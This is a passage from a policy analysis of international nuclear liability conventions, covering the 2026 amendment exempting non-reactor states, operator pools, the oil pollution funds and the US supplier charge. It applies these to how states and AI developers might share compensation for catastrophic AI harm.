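States without reactors had good reason to doubt that they should contribute at all. In most accidents, the damage would fall mainly on the host state, so unless the accident happened near a border or during transport, taxpayers in states without reactors would be compensating people in a country that had chosen nuclear power and enjoyed its benefits. Some states with reactors also had doubts, because they did not want to pay for accidents in countries with lower safety standards.

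The negotiations began to progress when the United States suggested using the shared money only for transboundary damage, meaning damage outside the host state. Countries without reactors would then be contributing to a fund for victims outside the host state, who might include their own residents, and the host state would compensate victims within its borders.

Some nuclear states firmly opposed a rule that favored foreign victims. They argued that liability law had always treated victims equally and that the rule might violate their constitutions. Others replied that equal treatment was a principle of civil liability and did not have to govern public money that states added on top. That reply has some force, because a government that asks foreign taxpayers for help can reasonably accept conditions on how to spend it. But domestic victims living near the border did not choose the reactor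 any more than their foreign neighbors did.

In 1995 Denmark and Sweden proposed splitting the fund into equal halves, one for domestic damage and one for transboundary damage. Any money unused after ten years would move to the other half. The negotiators, who had also dropped plans for a levy and an operators' pool, settled on a variation of this split. Under Article XI, half of the shared tier is open to all victims, and the other half goes to victims outside the host state whose losses the first half has not covered. Belgium tried to remove the distinction at the final conference but failed.

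Foreign victims do much better under this arrangement. Suppose the national tier is exhausted, the shared tier is 118 million SDR, and the unpaid losses are 900 million SDR in the host state and 100 million abroad. If the court divides the open half in proportion to losses, domestic victims receive 53.1 million SDR and foreign victims 5.9 million. Foreign victims also receive the reserved 59 million, so they recover 65 percent of their unpaid losses, while domestic victims recover 6 percent. Without the reserved half, both groups would recover about 12 percent.

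Article XI classifies victims by where the damage happens, so a foreign worker injured in the host state is a domestic victim, while a citizen of the host state whose farm across the border is ruined is a foreign one.

Official sources differ on what happens to money left over in the reserved half. If losses abroad were only 20 million SDR, most of that half would remain unspent. According to the U.S. Department of State, the balance then becomes available to domestic victims. The IAEA commentary describes the reserved half as exclusively for damage abroad. Article XI does not settle which reading is correct. The difference is important for the host state because members pay only what the claims require, so under the IAEA's reading they would keep the balance while domestic victims go unpaid.

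A host state can avoid this by guaranteeing a national tier of at least 600 million SDR, open to victims at home and abroad without discrimination, and notifying the IAEA before any accident. The whole shared tier is then available to all victims. This is a sensible exchange because foreign victims lose their reserved half, now worth about 59 million SDR, but gain access to a national tier that is at least 300 million SDR larger.

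### The vote that kept non-nuclear states paying

The reserved half did not satisfy every state without reactors. At the 1997 conference New Zealand proposed exempting all of them from contributions. In a roll-call vote, 18 states supported the proposal, 19 opposed it and 21 abstained.

The conference did accept a narrower exemption, under which states without reactors pay nothing if they are on the minimum UN rate of assessment. The U.S. Department of State explains this as a way to help very small developing countries, such as Pacific island nations, join. Other states without reactors still have to contribute according to their UN rate.

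### The amendment of January 2026

Almost three decades later, the parties reversed that vote. Four of the twelve asked for a conference, which on 13 January 2026 adopted an amendment that would exempt all states without reactors from contributing.

The preamble in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2026) gives two main reasons for the change. The burden should be divided more fairly, given that many states have decided not to install reactors, and a global liability system can deliver its benefits only if those states join. The parties had discussed the change at a meeting in June 2025. The IAEA's *Fifth Meeting on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025) reports that industry representatives there also pressed for wider membership because it would give suppliers, investors and insurers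 legal certainty.

The Embassy of Ghana called the old rule "a real and practical barrier to accession" for many developing countries. Only three African states (Ghana, Benin and Morocco) belong to the convention, which the embassy attributes to worries about financial obligations. It argues that the amendment ties payments more closely to actual nuclear risk and lets African countries that are considering nuclear power prepare without an immediate financial burden.

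This explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because the sums are so small. Of the twelve parties, only Benin and Montenegro have no reactors, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation*, and exempting both reduces the shared tier by 3,756 SDR, or about £4,000. That is the most the two countries together would have paid after a nuclear disaster, and a finance ministry is unlikely to reject a treaty over that amount. A richer country without reactors would owe more, and any country's bill could grow as others joined, so officials may have worried about an obligation they could not put a figure on in advance. Asking a parliament to promise even a small sum for other countries' reactors is also awkward.

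The amendment also doesn't match payments to risk as closely as the embassy suggests. Ghana and Morocco have no nuclear power plants, but they have research reactors, so they will still have to contribute. In the three-state example, the amendment would save C its 800,000 SDR. But if C had a single one-megawatt research reactor, it would still owe the 800,000 SDR, plus only 300 SDR for the reactor itself. A country with a large store of spent fuel but no reactor would pay nothing, even though the shared money could be used to compensate victims of an accident at the store.

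### Who loses from the exemption

The shared tier shrinks by the amount that exempt states no longer pay. The amendment replaces one sub-paragraph of Article IV but doesn't change the second part of the formula, so members still split the 10 percent among all parties according to their UN rates, including the parties that pay nothing. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero confirms that the contributions of states with reactors do not change.

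Recruiting more states without reactors, which is the purpose of the amendment, will therefore slightly reduce the money for victims while increasing the population it has to cover. Suppose that a fourth state, with a UN rate of 10 percent and no reactors, joins the three in the example after the amendment takes effect. Before the ceiling, A and B together had owed 131.2 million SDR. They now owe 128.4 million, because the newcomer's UN rate lowers their shares of the second part and nobody pays the newcomer's own share.

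The effect is limited because the second part is only about 9 percent of the total before the ceiling. The ministry considers the likely impact minimal, which is probably right for the states most likely to join. Still, the parties could have avoided it by leaving exempt states out of the calculation. Reactor states would then have divided the full 10 percent among themselves.

For now, the old rule still applies. The amendment takes effect only when every party has ratified it, so that two versions of the convention never operate side by side. Any states that join before then will also have to ratify it. These could soon include Lithuania and Poland, which a July 2026 proposal would authorize to join, according to the European Parliament's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage and its amendment* (2026). The UK had not yet ratified the amendment when its government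 laid it before Parliament on 22 April 2026, but the government said it expected ratification to progress quickly.

### What remains of solidarity

In 1997 the idea that nearly every member should contribute something survived by one vote, and in 2026 the conference abandoned it by consensus. The consensus is weak evidence that states have rejected solidarity as a reason to pay, because the change cost the governments at the conference nothing. Ten of the twelve parties have reactors, and the amounts they owe stay the same. The other two, Montenegro and Benin, gain from the change, but only Montenegro attended.

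States with reactors had reasons other than fairness for wanting new members. The British ministry's main argument for the amendment is that wider membership makes claims outside the treaty system less likely. When a country joins, channeling applies to its residents too, so they can no longer sue a foreign supplier in their own courts after an accident in another member state. To a country that exports nuclear technology, this protection is worth far more than £4,000. States without reactors therefore still give up a legal right when they join, rather than money.

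Some solidarity between states remains under the amendment. States with reactors promise money to people in countries that contribute none, and they reserve half of it for victims outside the host state. They also still divide part of the bill among themselves by ability to pay. But countries are no longer expected to help pay for a risk they have chosen not to run.

That expectation has lasted among the thirteen Brussels members, but it was bound to be harder to defend to New Zealand. Most countries host no frontier AI developer, so an AI treaty that aimed to be worldwide would probably face the same demand for an exemption. Granting it might cost the fund little, as it has under the Convention, but it would leave nearly the whole bill with a handful of governments. In the nuclear case, the negotiators felt they had to limit the bill for the largest of those governments.

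## Making the industry pay across borders instead of states

Under both nuclear conventions, taxpayers fund the shared tier, even where private companies own the reactors and keep the profits. *Perspective on the Pros and Cons of a Pooling-type Approach* (Carroll, 2008) describes a common complaint that nuclear liability law sets low limits on what operators owe and so leaves the public bearing the risks.

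Companies, instead of states, could pay for one another's accidents across borders. The negotiators of the 1997 convention spent more than three years on this idea before giving it up. Governments had already set up such a system for oil spills, and it still operates.

### Two drafts that would have charged operators

According to the IAEA commentary, the agency's secretariat wrote the first draft of a supplementary treaty, which delegates came to call the "levy draft". In December 1991 France and the United Kingdom proposed an alternative, the "pool draft". Both drafts would have combined money from operators with money from governments.

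The levy and the pool seem to have differed mainly in who would organize the operators' contribution. Under a levy, states would have had to impose a compulsory charge on their nuclear companies. The pool draft had four tiers, according to the IAEA's 1992 report on the talks. The operator would first pay what the Paris or Vienna Convention required, then raise more through its own commercial arrangements. The host state would pay next, and all member states together would pay last. Some delegates feared that these tiers would not raise enough for victims. Compulsory pooling had most of the support at that stage, though others preferred voluntary pools, either regional or worldwide.

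In May 1993 France, Germany and the United Kingdom were looking for a compromise between the two drafts. They expected it to be based on improvements in nuclear safety, according to the IAEA's 1993 report, but had no specific proposal. By February 1994 delegates still could not agree on a tier funded jointly by operators. Denmark and Sweden had meanwhile suggested writing the host state's tier into the Vienna Convention. That left contributions from all member states as the only part of a supplementary treaty that still looked achievable, as the IAEA's 1994 report shows. Some delegations wanted to keep discussing the operators' tier, but in March 1995 the committee deleted both drafts.

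The committee was left with state money because two rival designs blocked each other, not because it had decided that the industry ought not to pay. According to the IAEA's 1995 report, France also insisted at the March 1995 session that any sharing of costs required equivalent safety levels. That objection applied to governments as much as to companies, yet governments eventually accepted the risk for themselves.

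### How operators share losses within one country

National pools of operators already existed. Faure and Vanden Borre (2008), in *Compensating Nuclear Damage*, illustrate the American one with a hypothetical accident that does $7 billion of damage. At the amounts then in force, the liable operator's insurance pays the first $300 million. The owners of all 104 American power reactors split the other $6.7 billion equally, or $64.4 million per reactor. They pay at most $15 million per reactor a year, so collection takes five years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission advances the money so victims do not have to wait. Owners could owe at most about $100 million per reactor for one accident, which gave the pool a capacity of roughly $10.5 billion.

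Germany had a smaller version before it closed its reactors. In 2001 the four parent companies of its nuclear plants signed a "solidarity agreement" that guaranteed about €2.2 billion, on top of €256 million of ordinary insurance. They would pay only if neither the liable operator nor its parent could. The formula for dividing the guarantee used the square root of each reactor's thermal power, so a reactor four times as powerful as another counted only twice as much. E.ON's share was about 42 percent.

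### The case for an international pool

Faure and Vanden Borre want the international conventions to follow the American example and replace the publicly funded tiers with money from operators. They call those tiers a "pure subsidy" to the nuclear industry. If operators do not bear the cost of the damage they may cause, nuclear electricity is too cheap compared with other sources, and operators have less reason to spend on safety.

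The sums look manageable. In 2008 nine Western European countries had 135 reactors between them, and €10 million per reactor would have raised €1.35 billion. Replacing the full €800 million of public money in the amended Brussels treaty would have taken less than €6 million per reactor.

A second argument, which Faure and Vanden Borre take from the economist Göran Skogh, matters more for AI. An insurer has to estimate the chance of an accident before it can set a premium, but companies that agree to divide a loss afterward do not need that estimate. This is an advantage for a new technology with no record of catastrophes.

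Faure and Vanden Borre also expect the members of a pool to monitor one another, because one badly run plant increases everyone's potential bill. Operators know more about reactors than insurers do, so they are better able to spot a dangerous plant and exclude it or charge it more.

How closely members would monitor each other depends on the size of the pool. Among 104 equal members, each pays less than 1 percent of the shared loss from another's accident, so each gains little by paying for inspections and may leave them to the others. E.ON, with its 42 percent share, had far more reason to care how its German competitors ran their plants. The American pool also charges the same for every reactor, whatever its technology or safety program, so a careful owner cannot reduce its bill. By contrast, the insurer that covers the first $300 million can reduce a reactor's premium by 20 percent or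 raise it by 30 percent, depending on an engineering rating.

The German legal scholar Norbert Pelzer also saw advantages in an international pool, but thought companies should be free to stay out. As Faure and Vanden Borre report, Pelzer argued that "there is no universal risk community of operators", and that compelling a company to pay for an accident in someone else's reactor might violate constitutional property rights in countries such as Germany. A company would also have to show the potential debt in its accounts, which might lower its share price. It might still choose to join, because a well-funded pool would protect it from political pressure after a disaster to pay more than the law required.

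Faure and Vanden Borre reply that a voluntary pool might never form, and that its members could later change the terms and leave victims without the money. They would make participation compulsory, but only among countries whose plants are comparably safe. A single European regulator would issue permits and decide how operators insure themselves. The money would become available gradually, over perhaps ten years.

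European experience supports their doubts about voluntary pools. Nuclear operators founded ELINI, a mutual liability insurer, at the end of 2002, and four years later it could cover at most about €105 million. But a compulsory pool needs an agreement between governments, which had already failed to reach one in the 1990s.

### The American charge on nuclear suppliers

The United States has a way to make companies pay without an international pool. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation lets each government decide how to finance its contribution. Under the Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007, the American government recovers its contribution from nuclear suppliers, the companies that sell goods and services to nuclear plants. The charge applies to foreign accidents that the domestic operators' pool does not cover.

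Suppliers pay nothing until an accident abroad obliges the United States to contribute. The government then divides the cost among them by a "risk-informed" formula, which the act requires the Secretary of Energy to set by regulation. The formula must account for what each supplier sells, how much and for what purpose, and how hazardous the goods, services and any transport are. Faure and Vanden Borre put the total cost at 40 to 100 million SDR, depending on which other states belong to the convention.

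It is reasonable to charge suppliers for a foreign accident because channeling protects them from foreign lawsuits, and the charge in effect pays for that protection. Economists object that channeling gives suppliers less reason to prevent accidents, since nobody can sue them. The charge restores some of that incentive, but perhaps not all of it, because a supplier's share may be smaller than the risk it creates.

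A supplier could reasonably object that it might have to pay for an accident at a plant it never served, perhaps an accident caused by a competitor's defective part. The formula also requires officials to compare the dangers of very different products, such as a valve and a fuel shipment. No company can work out its bill in advance, because its share depends on what all the others have sold. In 2008 suppliers were considering setting up their own insurance company to cover the charge.

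Victims abroad do not need to worry about any of this, because the United States owes its contribution under the treaty whether or not its suppliers pay. The American treasury therefore bears the risk that a supplier goes bankrupt.

### What oil companies pay for tanker spills

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds) are the clearest example of companies paying across borders. A tanker's owner is strictly liable for oil pollution and must carry insurance, but can normally limit its liability, to about 90 million SDR for the largest ships. If the damage exceeds that limit, or the owner cannot pay, an international fund set up under a 1992 treaty brings total compensation up to as much as 203 million SDR (about $270 million). According to IOPC Funds' *Explanatory Note* (2025), 122 states belong to this fund. Of these, 33 also belong to a Supplementary Fund, which raises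 the limit to 750 million SDR (about $1 billion).

Anyone who receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in a year must pay into the fund. Most contributors are companies, but a government body that receives that much oil must pay too. Member governments report the names and quantities, and the fund invoices each contributor based on its tonnage. If a company does not pay, its government is not liable unless it has volunteered to be. The Supplementary Fund is a small exception. It treats every member state as receiving at least a million tonnes, and the government pays for any shortfall.

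The 1992 fund levied about £221 million from 2013 to 2024, including administration costs, and later returned about £11 million of it. Annual levies ranged from nothing in 2020 to £63 million in 2024. Even in 2024 the charge was only about 4.2 pence per tonne of oil, so a company that received 10 million tonnes a year owed roughly £420,000. The most the fund levied for a single spill in this period was £41 million, over three years, for the *Agia Zoni II*. No spill has yet involved the Supplementary Fund.

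This record counts against Pelzer's view that companies in different countries have too little in common to share losses. Oil companies have helped pay for unrelated companies' accidents for decades, under a treaty that required it. But £41 million over three years does not show whether an industry could raise billions after one disaster.

The oil funds also differ from a nuclear operators' pool in who contributes. Shipowners cause the spills, but the companies that receive the cargo pay once the owner's liability runs out. When it seemed that the Supplementary Fund would shift too much of the cost onto the oil industry, shipowners volunteered to refund half of what it pays out.

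### Three ways to charge for AI

All three designs could in principle apply to AI, although what follows is extrapolation. In a pool like the nuclear operators' one, frontier AI developers would divide any loss that the responsible developer could not pay, even if a strict liability law made that developer pay first. Under a charge like the American one on nuclear suppliers, each state would owe money under a treaty and recover it from its own AI industry, including chip makers and cloud companies. Nuclear suppliers get protection from lawsuits in return for the charge, and AI suppliers would probably ask for the same.

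Under the oil model, any company that bought more than a certain amount of AI services in a year would receive an invoice for a contribution, much as a refinery does for the oil it receives.

### Could a pool of AI developers pay?

A developers' pool would be fragile because a few firms would supply most of the money. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five developers have to provide $10 billion, with shares of 35, 25, 20, 12 and 8 percent. The table compares defaults in this pool with a single default in a pool of 104 equal members.

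| Who cannot pay | Money raised if the others pay only their own shares ($ billion) | Increase in the others' bills if they must fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| One of 104 equal members | 9.9 | 1% |
| AI developer with 8% | 9.2 | 9% |
| AI developer with 35% | 6.5 | 54% |
| AI developers with 35% and 25% | 4.0 | 150% |

If a member of the American nuclear pool fails to pay, the other members can be made to cover the shortfall, but only until each reaches its maximum. The owners would still have been below that maximum after the $7 billion accident, but if an accident used the whole pool, they could not pay more and part of the money would be missing.

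At least one member of an AI pool would almost certainly be unable to contribute, because the pool would open only after the responsible developer had paid all it could. If the largest firm also had the most widely used systems, it might well be the one responsible. A treaty meant to provide victims with $10 billion would therefore need nominal commitments of about $15.4 billion, so that $10 billion remained without the largest member's contribution.

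The surviving firms might also struggle to pay, because the catastrophe that created the bill could reduce their income. If one company's AI agent disabled hospitals and banks in thirty countries, governments might suspend similar systems from its competitors, customers might cancel contracts, and investors might withdraw. Oil companies face less of this problem, since a tanker spill barely affects the demand for oil.

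Spreading the payments over ten years would help, because the developer with a 25 percent share would owe $250 million a year instead of $2.5 billion at once. But victims cannot wait ten years, so somebody would have to advance the money, as the nuclear regulator does in the United States. For sums this large, that would probably be a government, so the industry pool would still rely on public credit. If the developer failed after two years, the government would lose the remaining $2 billion.

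The American nuclear pool has not fully solved this problem either. Its insurer asks some reactor owners for guarantees from their parent companies, but the insurer itself covers only $30 million of unpaid contributions. Faure and Vanden Borre recount that federal auditors reviewed the arrangements in 2004 and declined to take a position on whether the owners could pay, although the regulator believed they could.

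An AI treaty could insist on stronger security, either a bank's letter of credit or government securities held in escrow, both of which the American rules also accept. The money would then be available even if the developer collapsed. But banks charge for letters of credit and escrow ties up capital, and payment after the event was supposed to avoid such costs.

One advantage of concentration is that it would make mutual monitoring worth the effort. A developer with a 25 percent share would owe a quarter of the pool's bill for a competitor's catastrophe, so it would want to know how that competitor tested its systems. But the competitor would be reluctant to open its laboratory to a rival, and if members could expel one another from a compulsory pool, they could use safety as an excuse to shut out competition. An independent inspector would be safer, but the pool would then lose much of the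 benefit that Faure and Vanden Borre expect from experts watching their peers. France's condition of equivalent safety would also be hard to meet, particularly between American and Chinese developers.

A combination of the other two designs looks more reliable. States would owe the money to one another, so victims' compensation would not depend on any company's survival, and each state would recover its payment from a wide group of AI customers. If 20,000 large customers shared a bill of $10 billion, the average payment would be $500,000, and one customer's bankruptcy would hardly reduce the total collected.

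This arrangement would charge customers such as banks and airlines, which have little control over the safety of the AI services they buy, and spare the developers, who have the most control. One remedy, based on the shipowners' agreement, is to make developers refund part of what their customers pay, in installments small enough for the developers to survive.

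## Whether governments should put public money behind AI harm

Even a compensation pool run by AI developers would probably need a government to advance the money after a large disaster. It is harder to say whether governments should also bear part of the loss. Both nuclear conventions divide the excess among member states, but a treaty on AI could leave it to the host state or rule out public money.

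### The case for a shared tier

If an American company's AI agent disabled hospitals in Kenya and the company went bankrupt paying the first claims, the other patients would normally have no claim on the American government. Suing in a foreign court is also slow. The litigation over the tanker *Amoco Cadiz*, which broke up off the French coast in 1978, took 13 years, according to the commentary in *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) by the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law. A shared tier would give the Kenyan victims a legal right to public money.

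A treaty is needed only if private insurers cannot cover catastrophic AI losses. Tran argues that private insurance works best when harm is foreseeable and limited and it is fairly clear who is liable. Catastrophic AI harm meets none of these conditions well, and CSIS says insurers are already retreating from AI risks. Victims in poorer countries may have neither a developed insurance market nor effective courts.

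Tran's most encouraging precedent is the international compensation scheme for people injured by COVID-19 vaccines. It paid without proof of fault and covered people in conflict zones and in countries with weak legal systems. Tran concludes that AI liability will probably need several layers, including pooled compensation and risk-sharing between states. Principle 7 of the commission's principles similarly recommends that treaties on particular hazardous activities include, where appropriate, "industry and/or State funds" for damage that the operator cannot cover.

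The comparison with vaccines is generous to AI, though, because the scheme removed an obstacle to something governments wanted everyone to have quickly. It is much less clear that they should want the same for frontier AI. Tran also worries that minimum amounts like those in the Paris system could keep poor countries out, but this problem is smaller than it looks, because a state with no operators on its territory has no operator's tier to fund.

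A government could also create a public layer on its own. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes one modeled on the Price-Anderson Act. A national layer would be far easier to set up than a treaty, but it would cover victims abroad only if the legislature chose to.

### Should the host state pay alone?

The host government can license a developer, inspect it, shut it down and tax its profits, while another state, such as Kenya, can do none of this. If the host had to pay whatever the developer could not, it would have a strong reason to regulate well, and taxpayers elsewhere would not have to pay for its mistakes. Some nuclear laws already give the state a similar role. *Exceptional Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (Luhaibi, Bentria and colleagues, 2026) compares Ukraine and Saudi Arabia and finds that both recognize that the state may step in when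 the operator's money is not enough, though Ukraine's law is more explicit.

Internationally, the commission's 2006 principles come closest to a general rule. They cover lawful activities that risk causing significant harm abroad. Under Principle 4, the state of origin (broadly, the host state) should make the operator liable without proof of fault and require it to carry insurance or other security. In appropriate cases, it should also require the industry to set up a national fund. If these measures fall short, the state "should also ensure that additional financial resources are made available".

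The International Law Commission explains in its commentary that the state must ensure money is available but does not necessarily have to supply it. The state could instead tax the industry's customers, which the commission suggests for activities with very few operators and directly interested customers. Frontier AI has few developers but a great many customers. Compensation can also count as "adequate" when it is less than full, as long as it is not arbitrary or grossly out of proportion to the damage.

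The principles are also not binding. The UN General Assembly only took note of them (Pemmaraju (2023), introduction to *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*). They apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". This would cover a released pathogen but might not cover a software failure that stopped banks from making payments, which is among the easiest AI catastrophes to imagine.

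Under international law, states have a duty to prevent harm and are expected to authorize dangerous activities in advance, assess their effects abroad and monitor them. A host state that breaches this duty owes full reparation, and Article XV of the 1997 convention leaves such claims intact. But the victims' government would have to prove the breach, which would be difficult for AI because states have not agreed on what counts as careful regulation.

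During the negotiations that led to the 1997 nuclear treaties, some governments proposed making states directly liable, so that one government could claim from another without proving a breach. They later withdrew their proposals, probably because the idea had little support in existing law and became less necessary as the talks went on. According to the commission, states have accepted this kind of liability essentially only for activities in outer space. The Vienna Convention, which the talks were meant to modernize, covers victims' claims against operators, not claims between states, as the IAEA commentary explains. By the end, the treaties also provided victims with money from the national and shared tiers, up to a known limit, without requiring any government to accept an open-ended debt to another.

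Governments that host AI developers would probably resist an open-ended debt for the same reason. Some could not pay it anyway, since a small country that hosted a large developer might face a bill bigger than its annual budget. A developer that disliked the resulting regulation could also move to a country outside the treaty.

### The case against any public money

Opponents of public funding object to both arrangements. According to Tran, state-backed compensation could leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits. It might also encourage developers to take more risks, and governments to compete for their business by regulating less. The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took a similar position in September 2026. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reports his message to AI companies as "We cannot absolve you of responsibility" and says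 the government refuses to act as their liability shield.

This is the "polluter pays" principle applied to AI. According to the commission, the principle began as an economic rule that an activity should bear its own costs, so that governments would not distort trade by subsidizing those costs. A state that paid for its AI companies' accidents would give them a similar advantage over foreign competitors. But the principle is a policy argument and does not prohibit public funding. In 2004 an arbitral tribunal ruling on a dispute between France and the Netherlands over pollution of the Rhine found that the principle was not part of general international law.

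Tran adds that AI, unlike vaccination, does not clearly produce a public good. In economics, a public good benefits people whether or not they pay, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Vaccination comes close because it also protects people who refuse the vaccine. A subscription to an AI model does not, because the company can cut off anyone who stops paying. But electricity companies can also cut off customers who don't pay, and governments still put public money behind nuclear power.

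The public-good argument is a stronger objection to subsidizing developers than to compensating victims. A government that joins a shared tier buys cover for its residents, many of whom may never have used the system that harmed them. The tier subsidizes the developer only if it reduces what the developer would otherwise have to pay.

Tran also recognizes an exception where governments are deeply involved in the risky activity or benefit from it directly, for instance by deploying AI systems themselves. If a government ran its tax office or its army on a company's model, it would be hard to argue that the risk was purely private. This is a reason for that government to pay, but not for all states to share the cost.

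### What the opponents would do instead

Those who want developers to pay for AI harm usually start from strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier developers to people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger, who are already strictly liable under the law.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states published in July 2026, would make an AI company strictly liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, did more than $1 billion of property damage in a year, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. It would apply to companies that have trained a model with more than a set amount of computation, provisionally 10²⁶ operations. A company could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously. If several frontier developers had contributed to the model,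 a victim could collect the full amount from any of them, and that company could then seek contributions from the others.

Foreign victims might benefit too, because the bill applies wherever the harm occurs, as long as the model was available in the state that adopted it. But the bill does not require insurance or create a public fund. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a single failure could cause more damage than any insurer could absorb. The bill sets no cap on liability, but the developer probably could not absorb such a loss either, so victims might win their case against a company that cannot pay.

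Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed forcing AI firms to buy nuclear-style insurance, according to the headline of a November 2025 *Financial Times* article cited by Tran. As described there, the proposal would oblige companies to insure themselves, but states would not share the cost. Bengio did ask for public money in London that month, but for research on AI risks, according to *Govt action on AI risks is humanity's most important project, Bengio says* (Hersey, 2025). Adopting only the operator's tier of nuclear liability law would help victims of moderate accidents but leave open who pays after a catastrophe. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer funded by frontier developers, which could raise the limit on coverage but not remove it.

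### Whose incentives would public money weaken?

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when somebody else bears the cost. A shared tier could in principle create this tendency in the developer, the host government or both.

An example with invented figures helps separate them. A developer that can pay at most $20 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, all of it abroad. A safety measure that costs $150 million a year would halve that chance and reduce the expected damage by $250 million a year, so it is worth its cost to society. The host state owes 40 percent of any shared tier, which for simplicity has no upper limit. The last two columns show how much the measure would save the developer and the host in expected payments each year.

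| Arrangement | Developer pays ($ billion) | Host state pays ($ billion) | Other states pay ($ billion) | Victims bear ($ billion) | Developer saves ($ million a year) | Host saves ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, no public money | 20 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| No cap, host pays the rest | 20 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 150 |
| No cap, states share the rest | 20 | 12 | 18 | 0 | 100 | 60 |
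| $5 billion cap, states share the rest | 5 | 18 | 27 | 0 | 25 | 90 |

Without a cap, the developer saves $100 million a year by taking the measure, whoever pays the rest. That is less than the measure costs, so a developer that considered only its own money would not take it. Its incentive is too weak because there is a limit to what it can lose. Public money that arrives after the developer has paid everything it has does not weaken that incentive further.

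A cap on liability does make moral hazard worse, cutting the saving to $25 million. Nuclear law usually combines caps with public money, which may be why critics treat the two as one subsidy, but Germany's unlimited liability shows that they can be separated. It also matters when the shared tier starts to pay. If it opened at a fixed amount of damage, as the Brussels tier does, it would sometimes pay while the developer still had money. To avoid moral hazard, an AI treaty would leave out the cap and make the developer pay first.

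The effect on the host government depends on what the shared tier replaces. If the host would otherwise pay the rest alone, sharing reduces what it saves through good regulation from $150 million a year to $60 million. But a host currently owes foreign victims nothing in most cases, and compared with that, sharing raises the saving from zero to $60 million. Tran's fear of a race to the bottom is therefore a good reason to prefer host-state liability to a shared tier, but not to reject both.

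The nuclear conventions reduce the problem by making the host pay one tier alone before the others contribute. If the host in the third row paid the first $10 billion of public money alone and 40 percent of the remaining $20 billion, it would owe $18 billion, and the measure would save it $90 million a year. The other states would also have a financial interest in safety, although they could not regulate the developer. They might pay for safety work abroad, as Western European governments did at nuclear plants in Eastern Europe, or make safety standards a condition of membership.

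All this assumes that governments respond to expected costs as a company might. But a minister who will leave office long before any accident may ignore $150 million as easily as $60 million.

### Recovering the money from a careless developer

One possible remedy for moral hazard is to recover public money from an operator at fault, as the 1997 convention allows. Under Article IX, the state whose courts hear the case may pursue the claim on behalf of all the contributors.

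Letting governments recover their money from a careless developer achieves little in a catastrophe if liability is uncapped, because the developer has already lost everything. It is more useful with a cap. In the last row of the table, the developer pays $5 billion and keeps $15 billion. Suppose governments could recover that $15 billion whenever the developer had been careless, and that going without the safety measure counted as careless. The developer's expected payments would be $200 million a year without the measure and $25 million with it. The measure would therefore save the developer $175 million a year, which is more than it costs.

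So a cap combined with recovery could in theory make developers more careful than unlimited strict liability would, because only a careful developer would keep the benefit of the cap. But the governments would have to prove fault reliably, in this example in more than five cases out of six. If they succeeded in only half of all cases, the saving would fall to $100 million, and the developer would again skip the measure.

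That standard is hard to meet for AI. Governments can investigate more effectively than victims can, but they would still need an agreed account of what a careful developer does.

Another weakness of Article IX is that the host government decides whether its law allows recovery, even though the other states provide 60 percent of the shared money in the example. A host that wanted to protect a leading national company could leave the provision out. An AI treaty could make recovery compulsory and give every contributing state the right to start a claim. This would not strengthen the host government's own incentive to prevent harm, and might weaken it slightly, because the host would expect to get some of its money back.

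### What the disagreement depends on

Much of this dispute is about the factual question of whether developers and their insurers could pay for a catastrophe in full. If they could, public money would be unnecessary and its opponents would be right. If they could not, strict liability would still punish the developer but would leave many victims without compensation.

People also disagree about whether liability makes AI companies more careful. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will set premiums that reward safety, while a blog post from LawAI, a research group on AI law, argues that they will. If Schwarcz and Wolff are right, compulsory insurance would compensate victims without preventing many accidents, and direct regulation by the host state would matter more.

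The choice between a shared tier and host-state liability depends on how much of the damage would fall abroad and whether the host would pay for it without a treaty. Bessent's statement is little help in making that choice, because a government can refuse to protect a company from lawsuits and still compensate the company's victims.

Host-state liability also requires an identifiable host. A reactor stands in a single country, but an AI developer may have its headquarters in one country, train a model in a second and run it on servers in a third, and the person who misuses it may live in a fourth.

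## What would count as an AI incident, and which state would be its host

Before a government pays anything under either nuclear convention, someone has to establish that a nuclear incident happened, which operator is liable, and which member state hosts that operator's installation. The answers are usually obvious within a day of a reactor accident, but any of them could take years to settle after an AI catastrophe, and governments would owe nothing in the meantime.

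### How radiation keeps the definitions workable

The 1997 convention defines a nuclear incident as an occurrence, or a series of occurrences with the same origin, that causes nuclear damage. A grave and imminent threat of damage also counts, but only for the cost of preventive measures. Nuclear damage includes death, injury and loss of property. It also includes, as far as the law of the court hearing the case allows, the economic loss that follows from these, the cost of restoring the environment, income lost through environmental damage, the cost of preventive measures, and other economic loss.

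That list is long, but apart from preventive measures, it covers only losses that result from radiation from a nuclear installation or from material on its way to or from one. Instruments can detect radiation, and it can have come from only a limited number of places. The host state designates or recognizes the operator of each installation, so nobody has to work out after an accident who was in charge.

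If an AI treaty copied this definition and replaced "radiation" with "the actions or output of an AI system", the damage alone might not show whether the treaty applied. A corrupted database looks much the same whether an AI agent, a human hacker or a careless engineer corrupted it. If CrowdStrike's engineers had used an AI tool to write the faulty update of 2024, a court would have to decide whether the tool's contribution was large enough to make the outage an AI incident.

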